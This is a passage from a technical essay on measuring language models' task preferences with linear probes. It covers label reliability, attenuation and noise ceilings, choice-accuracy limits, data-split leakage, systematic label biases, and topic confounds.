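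A penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) simulated assessments of 100 items with 20 comparisons each and tried four penalties. All four substantially reduced the bias when the pairs were random. Under adaptive pairing, which matches items with similar numbers of wins, only one did. That penalty is equivalent to giving each item a tiny fraction of a win and of a loss against every other item. The penalty most common in educational work depends on how far an item's win rate is from 50%. Adaptive pairing compares strong items with other strong items, so they win only a little more than half the time and this penalty hardly affects them. Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap correction, which removed most of the bias in their simulations.

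More data and less extreme pairing also help. Kimbell describes simulations by the developers of one adaptive system, in which the index was too high for roughly the first ten rounds under every condition they tried. Adaptive selection made the inflation worse when judges found the items hard to tell apart. The developers recommended pairing items at least 1.5 apart on the logistic scale, a gap at which the favourite wins 82% of the time, and running at least 15 rounds at that gap. Jayasinghe and colleagues choose some pairs at random, and they rely on this to prove that their estimates converge despite adaptive selection. Random pairs also supply the comparisons between distant items that were missing in the coin-toss example.

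These results come from human judges, and the size of the inflation won't carry over directly to language models. The inflation should be small in *Utility Engineering*, where each outcome has about 720 answers. With 15 comparisons per task, an index computed from the fit would be much less trustworthy.

A fully independent repeat avoids the problem because an item that was lucky in one run is no more likely to be lucky in the next. Coin tosses can produce an index above 0.8, but the expected correlation between two separate sets of coin tosses is zero. The second run must collect all its answers again and not start from the first run's utilities. Splitting one adaptive run into halves doesn't give the same protection, because results in one half influenced which pairs were chosen for the other.

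Kimbell reports three studies in which two groups of judges assessed the same work separately. In two mathematics studies, the groups' results correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to an index of about 0.9. In a study of essays on the theory of knowledge, the index was 0.95 but the correlation was only 0.64. Adaptive selection may not explain all of that difference, because the two groups may have had different ideas of a good essay.

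### Three repeat runs at 0.94

The earlier report on Gemma-3-27B has the most direct evidence about the reliability of a probe's labels. It fitted utilities from about 15 comparisons per task, then repeated the measurement three times with different random seeds. The new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. If all the runs are equally noisy, about 6% of the variance in one run's labels is random error, which limits how high a probe can score. Averaging all four runs would raise the labels' reliability to about 0.98.

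That figure is plausible for 15 answers. If a task's utility differs by 1 from those of the tasks it is compared with, its standard error is about 0.39. Errors of that size would make up 6% of the variance if the fitted utilities had a standard deviation of 1.6. But all three correlations involve the same original run, so they are weaker evidence than correlations from three separate pairs of runs would be.

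The runs are described as independent, with different seeds, but this doesn't establish whether each run chose its own pairs. A new seed would normally change the random starting pairs, and therefore the later pairs, which depend on the earlier answers. If the runs did reuse the pairs, any pair-specific deviations recurred and counted as preference. How much this raised the correlation between runs depends on how the 15 comparisons were made. With one answer for each of 15 rivals, and the invented deviation of 0.5 per pair from the earlier example, the correlation between runs with new pairs would be about 0.93. With ten answers per pair, it would be about 0.87, because the deviations would then be larger than the sampling error. If the runs also repeated the order of the options, position effects would have recurred too.

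The figure also covers only one template, so it doesn't include variance from wording. It comes from the earlier measurement, and the later study has no equivalent. There, Gilg and colleagues train and test on separate runs, but the runs contain different tasks, so their utilities can't be correlated. The closest thing to a repeat is the "You are a helpful assistant" test, whose correlation of 0.975 suggests a reliability at least that high for its 200 tasks. Reliability may be lower across all 6,000 tasks, especially if the smaller set had more comparisons per task.

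Studies like these could repeat the measurement for a random sample of tasks with little extra computation. If the correlation between the two measurements is 0.94, a sample of 200 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 0.92 to 0.95. Each repeated task should have the same number of comparisons as before and be compared with tasks from the whole pool, because comparing the sampled tasks only with each other would be a different measurement.

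### Leaving out one source of tasks

Gilg and colleagues refit the utilities, leaving out one source of tasks at a time. These refits reuse stored comparisons, so they test whether the labels depend on the mix of tasks, but not whether the model would give the same answers if asked again.

The last column of this table gives the correlation calculated by assuming that the original labels have a reliability of 0.94 and that each remaining task loses comparisons in proportion to the number of tasks removed. Under these assumptions, removing a quarter of the tasks increases the error variance by a third, and the rest of the error is shared.

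| Source left out | Tasks left | Correlation with original utilities | Expected from lost comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,001 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Alpaca | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.990 |
| MATH | 2,996 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| BailBench | 3,600 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| STRESS-TEST | 3,398 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

In every case, the utilities changed more than this calculation predicts. Lower reliability probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.931 would require a reliability of about 0.54. Labels that noisy could hardly correlate at 0.867 with the probe's predictions, as these labels do for new tasks.

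One possible reason is that some tasks lost many more comparisons than others. Active selection pairs tasks with similar utilities, so a task whose closest matches were mostly from Alpaca could lose nearly all its comparisons when Alpaca is removed. The utilities may also depend on which other tasks are present, as they would if the choices don't fit a single scale. Deleting the same number of comparisons at random would help separate these effects from the effect of having less data.

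### Why the probe's direction moves more than the labels

For each refit, Gilg and colleagues trained a new probe and compared the direction of its weights with the original. They used the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cosine = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosines were 0.959 without BailBench, 0.830 without WildChat, 0.801 without STRESS-TEST, 0.748 without MATH and 0.705 without Alpaca. The lowest cosine corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the labels for the remaining tasks correlated at 0.931 with the original ones.

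A large angle between the weights doesn't have to mean a large difference in the predictions. The correlation between two probes' predictions is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the activations. This is the cosine formula with each direction weighted by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose that activations have only two entries, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But their predictions have a correlation of 0.98, because the entry on which they disagree hardly varies.

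Small errors in the labels can produce this kind of change. If we describe the activations by their principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation), random label errors with variance σ² give the weight on one component an error variance of

σ²λ / (λ + α)²

Here λ is the sum of squared activations along that component and α is the ridge penalty. The error is largest where λ equals α. The data determine the weights well when λ is much larger than α, and the penalty keeps them close to zero when λ is much smaller. Errors in the weights where λ is close to α can noticeably change the weight vector's direction while changing the predictions much less.

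Removing a source also changes the probe's training tasks, and the researchers chose the penalty again for each refit. The direction would therefore have moved even if every remaining label had stayed the same, so the cosines don't measure how much of the movement came from the labels. Training two probes on the same tasks with the same penalty, but with labels from two independent runs, would isolate the effect of label error.

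Gilg and colleagues warn against treating low cosine similarity between probes as evidence that the probes detect different features. Probes trained on different personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.09, yet each predicted the other personas' utilities better than expected from the correlation between the personas' utilities.

A probe's direction can still matter outside the original test set. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, the new probe predicted tasks from the same distribution almost as well as the original, but its predictions for unfamiliar topics were far less accurate. Two probes with nearly equal scores on ordinary test tasks can therefore generalise very differently. Steering also uses the direction, including any parts that hardly affect the predictions, because it adds the probe's weight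 vector to the activations to change the model's choices.

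## How label noise limits the score a probe can reach

No probe can predict the random errors in the labels used to test it, so these errors lower its correlation with the labels even if it has captured the model's preferences perfectly. This effect is called attenuation. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* credits the psychologist Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct for it.

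### The attenuation formula

Write g for a probe's prediction about a test task, and t for the repeatable part of the task's label, which is μ + s in the earlier notation. The label itself is then μ̂ = t + e. The covariance between predictions and labels is Cov(g, t) + Cov(g, e). If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, the last term is zero, so noise doesn't change the covariance. It does increase the variance of the labels, which is in the denominator of the correlation:

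r(g, μ̂) = Cov(g, t) / (SD(g) · SD(μ̂)) = r(g, t) · SD(t) / SD(μ̂) = r(g, t) · √R

Here SD is the standard deviation and R is the reliability, Var(t)/Var(μ̂). *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* applies the same reasoning to two noisy measurements from yeast, which are more closely related than they first appear.

Dividing an observed correlation by √R gives the corrected correlation, under these assumptions:

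- The error in a label is added to the repeatable part and is uncorrelated with it across the test tasks.
- The error is also uncorrelated with the probe's predictions. The separate measurement run for the test tasks makes this plausible.
- R describes the test labels themselves, with the same range of tasks, number of comparisons and conditions.
- There are enough tasks for chance to have little effect on r or R.
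- The systematic error s is zero. Otherwise the corrected figure is the probe's correlation with μ + s and not with the true utilities μ.

The errors don't have to be equally large for every task, since the formula uses only their average variance.

Because r(g, t) can't exceed 1, the expected score has a ceiling of √R. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that this ceiling holds for any function of the input, and that a predictor reaches it by matching the repeatable part of the labels, up to a change of scale and zero point. A nonlinear probe or a better choice of layer can therefore exceed the ceiling only by chance in a particular test.

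The ceiling is √R rather than R because only one of the two lists contains label noise. When researchers correlate two measurement runs, both lists are noisy, and the correlation falls by √R twice. The general formula for two noisy measurements with reliabilities R₁ and R₂ is

observed r = true r · √(R₁ · R₂)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this version to compare how irrelevant context affects different language models' answers to the same questions. On one benchmark, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, so noise couldn't explain why the observed correlations were close to zero.

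Researchers usually estimate R as a correlation, which makes it easy to mistake R for the ceiling. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reviews the literature and finds that this is the most common way of interpreting a ceiling based on split-half reliability. The mistake sets the ceiling too low, so the model looks closer to the ceiling than it is.

### Correcting a score of 0.86

The three repeat runs in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggest a reliability of 0.94, so label noise limits a probe's correlation to √0.94, or 0.970. Dividing the probe's score of 0.86 by 0.970 gives a correlation of about 0.89 after correcting for this noise.

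Random error therefore accounts for only 6 of the 26 percentage points of label variance that the probe leaves unexplained. The other 20 are repeatable differences between tasks that the probe misses. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which predicts which problems a language model will get better at during training, uses r²/R to measure the share of the explainable variance that a predictor captures. For this probe, the share is 0.74/0.94, or 79%.

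But the reliability of 0.94 comes from the training tasks, while the labels for the test tasks came from a measurement run of their own. This table shows how the interpretation of 0.86 depends on the reliability of the test labels:

| Reliability of test labels | Ceiling on r | Corrected r | Unexplained variance due to noise | Unexplained variance due to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.86 | 0% | 26% |
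| 0.94 | 0.970 | 0.89 | 6% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.949 | 0.91 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.96 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.74 | 0.860 | 1.00 | 26% | 0% |

If the reliability were 0.80 instead, the probe would be nearly perfect, and most of the unexplained variance would be noise.

A reliability that low seems unlikely for the test labels as a whole. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, reliability would fall from 0.94 to 0.80 only if each task had about four comparisons instead of 15. Reliability could also fall to about 0.80 for a narrower range of tasks, if the errors stayed the same size but the true utilities were only half as spread out. So 0.94 may be about right for the full test set but too high for a subset of similar tasks.

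### What a high score implies about the labels

Gilg and colleagues report correlations of 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B on new tasks. These scores set a lower limit on the reliability of the labels, R, which the study didn't measure with a repeat run. If no predictor can be expected to score above √R, then R must be at least r², where r is the reported correlation. Under the same assumptions as before, this gives lower limits of about 0.75 for Gemma's labels and 0.89 for Qwen's. With 1,000 test tasks, allowing for sampling error reduces them to about 0.72 and 0.88.

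The limit rules out a reliability of 0.80 for Qwen, but it rules out almost none of the values in the table above for Gemma. In the earlier report, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-120B got a correlation of 0.915, which implies a reliability of at least 0.84. Reliability can be this high even though the model often refused harmful requests, because refusals can distort the utilities in much the same way each time.

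An upper limit would need other evidence. A score of 0.867 is compatible with perfectly reliable labels and a mediocre probe.

### Errors in the training labels

Noise in training labels does much less damage than noise in test labels. The activations have essentially no measurement error, because the same text produces the same activations each time. All the noise is in the quantity the probe has to predict, which makes the fitted weights less certain but doesn't push them in any particular direction. For a fixed ridge penalty, the weights are a linear function of the labels:

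w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀμ̂

where X contains the training activations, with one row per task, and both X and μ̂ have been centred on zero. If researchers repeated the measurement many times, the average weights would be the ones that noise-free labels produce.

In any one run, label errors mostly cancel out because each probe weight depends on thousands of labels. For example, if a probe estimates the model's average utility for cooking tasks from 100 labels, each with a standard error of 0.4, the average has a standard error of 0.04.

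For ordinary regression with k weights and n training tasks, label noise with variance σ² adds roughly σ²k/(n − k) to the variance of the predictions for new tasks. A ridge probe has more weights than this formula allows, but the penalty restricts them. Suppose that it behaves like an ordinary regression with 400 weights, trained on 4,000 tasks, and that perfect training labels would give it a correlation of 0.89 with the repeatable part of the utilities. The table shows the expected score if only one set of labels is noisy:

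| Reliability of the noisy labels | Noise in training labels only | Noise in test labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The figure of 400 is invented. Noisy training labels would harm a more flexible probe more. A stronger penalty makes a probe less flexible, so the best penalty depends partly on how noisy the labels are. The choice of penalty may not matter much in practice. When Gilg and colleagues raised it from 1,000 to 21,544, the correlation on the validation tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

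Training on more tasks reduces the effect of training noise. Attenuation in the test score can be reduced by collecting more comparisons per test task. Adding test tasks gives a more precise estimate of the lowered correlation but doesn't reduce the attenuation, a point that *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, makes about errors of observation in general. Suppose researchers have enough comparisons to give 1,000 test tasks 15 each. If they used them on 250 tasks instead, with 60 comparisons each, the ceiling would rise from 0.970 to about 0.992, but the standard error of a correlation of 0.86 would double, from about 0.008 to 0.016. For training, it is usually better to spread the same number of comparisons over many tasks, with a few for each.

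Some researchers also correct for instability in the predictions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) trained ten variants of a model that predicts how authentic people find an image, then estimated the highest possible correlation as √(R of the human ratings · R of the predictions). Applied to a preference probe, this correction would estimate how well the average of many retrained probes could do. That is reasonable for studying the activations, but it overstates the accuracy of any single probe.

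### When a probe beats its own labels

Because a probe averages over many labels, its predictions can be closer to the true utilities than the labels it was trained on. Labels with reliability R have a correlation of √R with their repeatable part. If the training and test labels are equally reliable, a probe with an observed correlation of r with the test labels has a correlation of r/√R after correcting for label noise. This is higher than √R, so the probe is more accurate than its labels, whenever r is higher than R.

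At a label reliability of 0.94, the probe in the earlier report doesn't pass this test, since its corrected correlation is 0.89 and the labels' is 0.97. At a reliability of 0.80 it would pass, with 0.96 for the probe and 0.89 for the labels. If Qwen's labels also have a reliability of 0.94, its probe and labels are about equally good, at 0.97 each.

How the probe compares with the labels also depends on how many forced choices each task has had. If the error variance is inversely proportional to that number, a probe with a corrected correlation of 0.89 is more accurate than labels based on three forced choices per task and less accurate than labels based on four. For a new task, the probe would therefore be about as informative as the first three or four forced choices. All these estimates assume that s is zero.

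### The ceiling on choice accuracy

Choice accuracy has a different ceiling, because the model doesn't always choose the same option. Suppose it picks x over y with probability p. A predictor that has to name one option does best by naming the favourite, and it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling for a set of pairs is the average of this number:

ceiling on choice accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

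For three pairs with probabilities of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55, the ceiling on a probe's score is 76%. The ceiling equals (1 + decisiveness) / 2, where decisiveness is the average of |2p − 1|. Nutter and colleagues calculated a decisiveness of 65% for Qwen3-14B and 85% for Llama-3.3-70B, which would put the ceilings at about 83% and 93% if their fitted probabilities are right. The same probe could score 10 points higher on Llama-3.3-70B than on Qwen3-14B just because Llama's answers are more consistent.

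A probe can reach a higher score if researchers score it against the majority of several answers rather than a single answer. When the model prefers x with probability 0.75, x wins the majority of ten answers 95% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. When the probability is 0.55, x wins 62% of the time.

Putting observed frequencies into the formula overestimates the ceiling. If a language model is equally likely to choose either option in a pair, the more frequent choice gets an average of 62% of ten answers, so the estimated ceiling would be 62% instead of 50%. With one answer per pair, the estimate would always be 100%. To avoid this bias, researchers need many answers per pair, exact token probabilities or a fitted noise model. Psychologists have a similar problem when people disagree about how to classify something. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions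 of emotions* estimates the ceiling for models that predict emotion labels from how inconsistently participants label the same faces.

### Is 87% a cap?

The probe in the earlier report has a choice accuracy of 77%. According to a footnote, the cap is about 87% because the fitted utilities don't perfectly match the choices. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the probe gets 27 of the 37 percentage points available above chance, or 73%.

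Fitted utilities contain random errors, so the true utilities should predict fresh choices better than the fitted ones do. A probe that is closer to the true utilities than its training labels are could also predict those choices better, so the agreement between fitted utilities and choices isn't a strict cap on the probe's score.

A calculation gives an idea of the difference. If the utilities, predictions and noise are all normally distributed, and the pairs are random, then

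choice accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

where c is the correlation between the predicted difference in utility and the noisy difference that decides the choice. Suppose that fitted utilities with a reliability of 0.94 predict 87% of fresh answers. Then c is 0.918 for the fitted utilities and 0.918/0.970 = 0.947 for the true ones, which would predict about 90% of answers.

The cap could also be too high if the 87% was measured on the same choices used to fit the utilities, because the utilities would then partly fit the noise in those choices. Each task appears in 15 comparisons and each comparison involves two tasks, so there are only 7.5 comparisons per utility. With so few, fitted utilities would agree with more than half of the choices even if every choice were random.

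The number also isn't a strict limit for two other reasons. A maximum-likelihood fit doesn't maximize the number of choices predicted correctly, so a different ranking might agree with more of them. And a predictor given both tasks and their order, unlike this probe, could do better than any single scale by learning cycles or position bias.

In the same calculation, a probe with a corrected correlation of 0.89 would have a choice accuracy of about 82%, so the reported 77% is lower than expected from the correlation. A group of strongly disliked tasks may have raised the correlation, or the tested pairs may have been closer in utility than random pairs. If overfitting made the cap too high, that would also contribute to the difference.

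### Floors and headroom

A ceiling doesn't show how much of a probe's score comes from information that is easy to get without the model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that researchers also report a floor, the share of variance that a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts. The ceiling is the share that the full input can predict, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalized score is the fraction of the headroom that the probe recovers:

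(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that had to combine the results of several studies. When the test data changed, a probe's R² for one of the quantities needed to do this fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its R² fell because the data had become less informative, and the model's representation was about as good as before.

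Some well-known probes score close to the floor. They predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, while a classifier that used only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for these probes and set it to 1, which can only make the normalized score too low.

For a preference probe, label noise makes it possible to do better than that. The full text of a task can't predict random error, so the ceiling on R² is the reliability of the labels. The earlier report also has candidates for the floor. When tested on topics left out of training, the Gemma probe had a correlation of 0.82, and a probe trained on a small text-embedding model had a correlation of 0.35. A reader objected that this embedding model was too small to be a fair baseline. A larger one then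 did almost as well as activations from Gemma's pre-trained version, for which the report gives a correlation of 0.63. Treating 0.63 as the larger model's score on left-out topics gives these fractions of the headroom:

| Correlation used for the floor | Ceiling at R² = 0.94 | Ceiling at R² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (small embedding model) | 67% | 63% |
| 0.63 (approximate score of the larger one) | 51% | 46% |

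The choice of floor matters much more here than the correction for noise. Garg recommends reporting several baselines, from simple to rich, when no single choice is obvious. No choice is obvious for preferences, because an embedding model trained to predict utilities may itself pick up how good or bad a task seems. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their own text baseline may do this.

### Errors in the ceiling

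A ceiling is also an estimate, and neuroscientists have studied its errors. They use language and vision models to predict brain recordings, then divide the resulting correlation by a ceiling estimated from repeated recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the common estimators and compares them with simulations and real recordings.

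The standard methods for estimating the ceiling for averaged recordings work well when every repetition contains the same signal, the noise is independent, and there are enough stimuli. With few stimuli and a weak signal, they tend to overestimate the ceiling. Noise shared between repetitions also raises the estimate, because the methods count it as signal. If the signal differs between repetitions, for example because they come from different people, the estimate is too low, because these differences reduce the agreement between repetitions even though a model could predict them.

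Measurement runs with different templates can cause the same problem. In the earlier invented example, the expected correlation between runs was 0.70 with different templates and 0.94 with the same template. A probe trained and tested with a single template therefore has a ceiling of √0.94, or 0.97, rather than √0.70, or 0.84. If that probe scored 0.90, dividing by √0.70 would give an impossible corrected correlation of 1.08.

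Corrected values above 1 can also arise by chance. The correction divides r by the square root of R, and both are estimates, so errors in either can push the result past 1. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with realistic reliabilities and a true correlation of 0.80, and obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. A probe tested on only 50 tasks could have the same problem. With a reliability of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.95, its corrected value would be above 1 more than a third of the time, if the errors in r and R are independent.

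Sampling error matters much less in the larger studies. The earlier report's score of 0.86 comes from 2,000 test tasks and has a standard error of about 0.006. Its corrected value depends far more on whether 0.94 is the right reliability for the test labels.

When researchers know only a lower limit on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the uncorrected score to that score divided by the limit, with the upper end clipped at 1. If the test labels in the earlier report had a reliability of at least 0.80, the interval would be 0.86 to 0.96. Researchers should also report the unclipped value, because a value well above 1 on a large test probably means that the reliability doesn't describe the test labels or that the errors aren't independent. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that measurement error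 can raise a correlation as well as lower it.

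## How errors in the labels can raise a probe's score

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the test labels are unrelated to the probe's predictions. If the errors and predictions are positively related, the probe gets credit for predicting errors, and its correlation with the labels goes up instead of down.

### Shared comparisons

Suppose a researcher fits utilities to all the tasks together before dividing them into training and test tasks. A task's fitted utility depends on the utilities of its rivals, the tasks it was compared with, because beating a highly rated rival counts for more than beating a low-rated one. So if a training task's utility comes out too high by luck, the utilities of its rivals in the test set also tend to come out slightly too high. A lucky win over one of those rivals pushes that rival's utility down, but this effect is only about half as large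 as the upward one. With 15 equally informative comparisons per task, the errors of two tasks that were compared with each other would have a correlation of roughly 0.07.

This link raises the probe's score only if the two tasks also have similar activations, so that an error the probe learns from one affects its prediction for the other. Active selection makes that more likely, since it pairs tasks with similar utilities, and such tasks often share a topic. The effect should still be tiny, because the probe averages over many labels.

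An error shared by a group of tasks can distort the score more. Suppose harmful requests make up a tenth of the tasks, and their true utilities average 3 below the rest. They lose almost every comparison with other tasks, so the data barely constrain the size of the gap, and the joint fit estimates it as 4. The probe learns a gap of 4 from the training labels, and the test labels share the error. If the variance within each group is 1 and the probe explains 64% of it, the probe scores 0.92. On labels from a separate run that estimated the gap as 3, the same probe would score 0.89.

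Gilg and colleagues avoid linked errors by testing on separate tasks from a separate measurement run. Measuring the training tasks again would give new errors, but the probe has more weights than there are training tasks, so it could partly memorize their utilities. The researchers chose the ridge penalty using validation tasks taken from the training set. The best correlation on those tasks was 0.870, almost the same as the 0.867 on the test tasks. If the validation tasks came from the same run as the other training tasks, linked errors probably made little difference in this study.

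### A probe that fell from 84.5% to 61.5%

A faulty split between training and test data can have a much larger effect. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects the results of two earlier versions of the same paper. Its labels are people's choices, not utilities fitted to a model's choices, so the case concerns test design rather than Thurstonian error. Each item pairs two replies to the same conversation, one of which a person preferred. The probe reads the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small language model that runs its layers four times for every token.

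The linear probe takes the difference between the two replies' activations and predicts which reply the person chose. In the first version, each pair supplied two rows of data, the difference d and its negative −d, and a random split often put one row in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe has no constant term, so its score for −d is the negative of its score for d. If it classified a training row correctly, it also classified the matching test row correctly. Its accuracy was 84.5%, and fell to 61.5% when both rows of each pair were kept on the same side of the split and another fault was corrected.

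The same kind of leak pushed another probe's score down. This probe read one reply at a time, and for 74% of its test replies, the training set contained a partner reply from the same conversation with the opposite label. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, so it was right only 21.75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its corrected accuracy is 54.9%.

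The second version fixed the split but had a fault that lowered the score. It cut long conversations off at the end, which is where the two replies differ. Of the 8,000 test pairs, 649 had become identical inputs, and the scoring rule counted all of them as errors. (A separate, nonlinear predictor had fallen from about 95% to 65% once Kirin removed the effect of position bias.)

Kirin recommends splitting the data by the unit that generates the rows and checking that no unit appears on both sides of the split. For probes trained directly on a model's recorded choices, the unit should be the item, not the pair, because each item takes part in many pairs.

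### Errors that can be read from the text

Separate runs give no protection against a systematic error s that the activations encode, such as a template's bias towards long tasks.

In the simplest case, s is unrelated to the true utility μ. Let Vμ, Vs and Ve be the variances of the true utility, the systematic error and the random error. Let a be the share of Vμ that the probe can predict, and c the share of Vs. A probe that minimizes the squared error then has

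r² = (a·Vμ + c·Vs) / (Vμ + Vs + Ve)

while the square of its correlation with the true utilities is

a²·Vμ / (a·Vμ + c·Vs)

A larger Vs raises r whenever c is greater than the present value of r², which means that the systematic error is easier to predict than the label as a whole. It always lowers the correlation with the true utilities, as long as the probe can predict any of it. This invented example uses Vμ = 1, Ve = 0.06, a = 0.75 and c = 1:

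| Variance of s | Reliability of labels | Probe's score r | Correlation with true utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The bias raises the labels' reliability as well as the probe's score, so repeating the measurement with the same template would only make the labels look more trustworthy.

Reply length is an obvious possible explanation for a probe's accuracy, and it is easy to check. Kirin found that picking the longer reply matched the person's choice in 51.8% of pairs. A small model that used length and the overall size of the activations reached 52.9%, 8.6 percentage points below the linear probe. The simplest use of length therefore can't explain the probe's accuracy, but Kirin notes that measuring how much a probe relies on length in other ways would require comparisons matched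 for length. The same check would work for fitted utilities.

A less obvious possible source of error is that some tasks may be easier to start on than others, whatever they are paired with. If this ease sways the forced choices, single-task activations could well encode it. This is a variant of a reader's objection to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, and it could apply even though the probe sees only one task and so can't detect which of two the model is about to discuss.

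Some errors in the labels can't be predicted from the text. In the earlier report, the probe for GPT-OSS-120B did poorly on the safety-related topics that the model often refused, and did better on them when they were left out of training. If refusals had produced an error that the probe could predict from the text, including these topics in training should have helped. The errors look more like random noise, which is also the report's explanation.

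### Easy contrasts in the pool

A varied pool of tasks can produce a high score even if the labels contain no error at all. Suppose there are two equally large groups of tasks, the variance within each group is 1, and the difference between the groups adds a variance of 3. A probe identifies the group perfectly and explains a quarter of the variance within it. Then

r overall = √((3 + 0.25) / 4) = 0.90

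r within a group = √0.25 = 0.50

If the labels are normally distributed within each group, this probe would put two tasks from different groups in the right order about 99% of the time, but two tasks from the same group about 67% of the time. Its overall r also depends on the relative sizes of the groups, and would be 0.80 if one group made up a tenth of the pool and nothing else changed.

The task pools in this research contain strong contrasts. In the earlier report, for example, Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests. These differences are presumably real preferences, so predicting them should count in a probe's favour. But an overall r of 0.90 is not evidence that the probe can rank one maths problem above another.

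### What a text embedding can predict

If the score came only from plain features of the text, a probe trained on a general description of the text should do about as well. Gilg and colleagues test this by training a linear probe to predict the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers meant to capture its content. The probes trained on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations do better than this probe on both correlation and choice accuracy, and the lead is larger for topics left out of training.

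This is good evidence that topic, style and other features that the embedding captures don't account for the whole score. It is weaker evidence against a contribution from features that a chat model computes but the embedding may lack. For example, the choices could be biased by how difficult a maths problem is for Gemma or by how likely Gemma is to refuse a request.

The earlier report made a similar comparison between Gemma and its pre-trained version, whose activations predicted preferences less well. In the comments, its author conceded that this might be simply because later training teaches the model to gather information about the text at the tokens where a turn ends, which is where the probe reads it. A better description of the task would then look like a representation of preference.

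The baseline can also be too strong, because it may pick up how good or bad a task seems. When the probes were read at the end of the user's turn, the embedding probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the probes on the chat models did. It is therefore hard to estimate the amount of preference information from a probe's lead over the baseline.

Garg got a much clearer answer by changing the test material for some well-known probes that predict whether a statement is true. On two sets of statements comparing numbers, a predictor based on counts of short letter and word sequences reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe scores on those sets meant little. When Garg trained this predictor on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy dropped to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.

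### Topics left out of training

Gilg and colleagues do something similar with preferences. For each of 14 topics, they train a probe on the other 13 and use it to predict the utilities of tasks in the held-out topic. The correlation is 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen, compared with 0.867 and 0.943 for ordinary new tasks. A probe that had learned only each training topic's average would have no average for the new topic, so this result rules out simple memorizing of topics.

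However, the researchers pool the predictions for all 14 topics before they calculate the correlation, so differences between topics still affect it. In the two-group example, a probe that predicted each unseen group's average correctly but couldn't rank anything within a group would score √(3/4), or 0.87. Such a probe would match Gemma's 0.834 if differences between topics made up 70% of the variance in the labels, and Qwen's 0.872 if they made up 76%.

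Predicting the average of an unseen topic is still an achievement, though related topics in the training set may make it easier. For instance, when harmful requests are left out, the training tasks still include questions about security and attempts to manipulate the model. Pooling can also lower a probe's score, because the pooled correlation falls if the probe rates a whole topic too highly, even if it ranks the tasks within that topic perfectly. Calculating correlations separately within each held-out topic would show how much of the score comes from predicting topic averages and how much from ranking tasks within topics.

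Even those wouldn't expose a bias that works the same way across all types of task. For example, a probe that learned to respond to length in coding tasks would also respond to it in fiction.

### Removing the probe's direction

Gilg and colleagues do compute a separate correlation for each held-out topic in one experiment. They removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated these steps several times. The average correlation within held-out topics collapsed after the first removal, while the correlation on ordinary new tasks barely changed throughout.

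An r near 0.87 on familiar topics is therefore weak evidence that a probe measures anything general. The original direction passes the harder test, so its score probably does not come only from features tied to particular topics.

The researchers conclude that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds. That can't be a complete explanation, because the second direction predicts the model's utilities under various persona prompts almost as well as the first does, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The experiment also can't separate a general preference from a general bias, because ridge regression puts whatever predicts the labels in every topic into the first direction, whether it is a preference or a reaction to length.

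### Changing the preference and keeping the task

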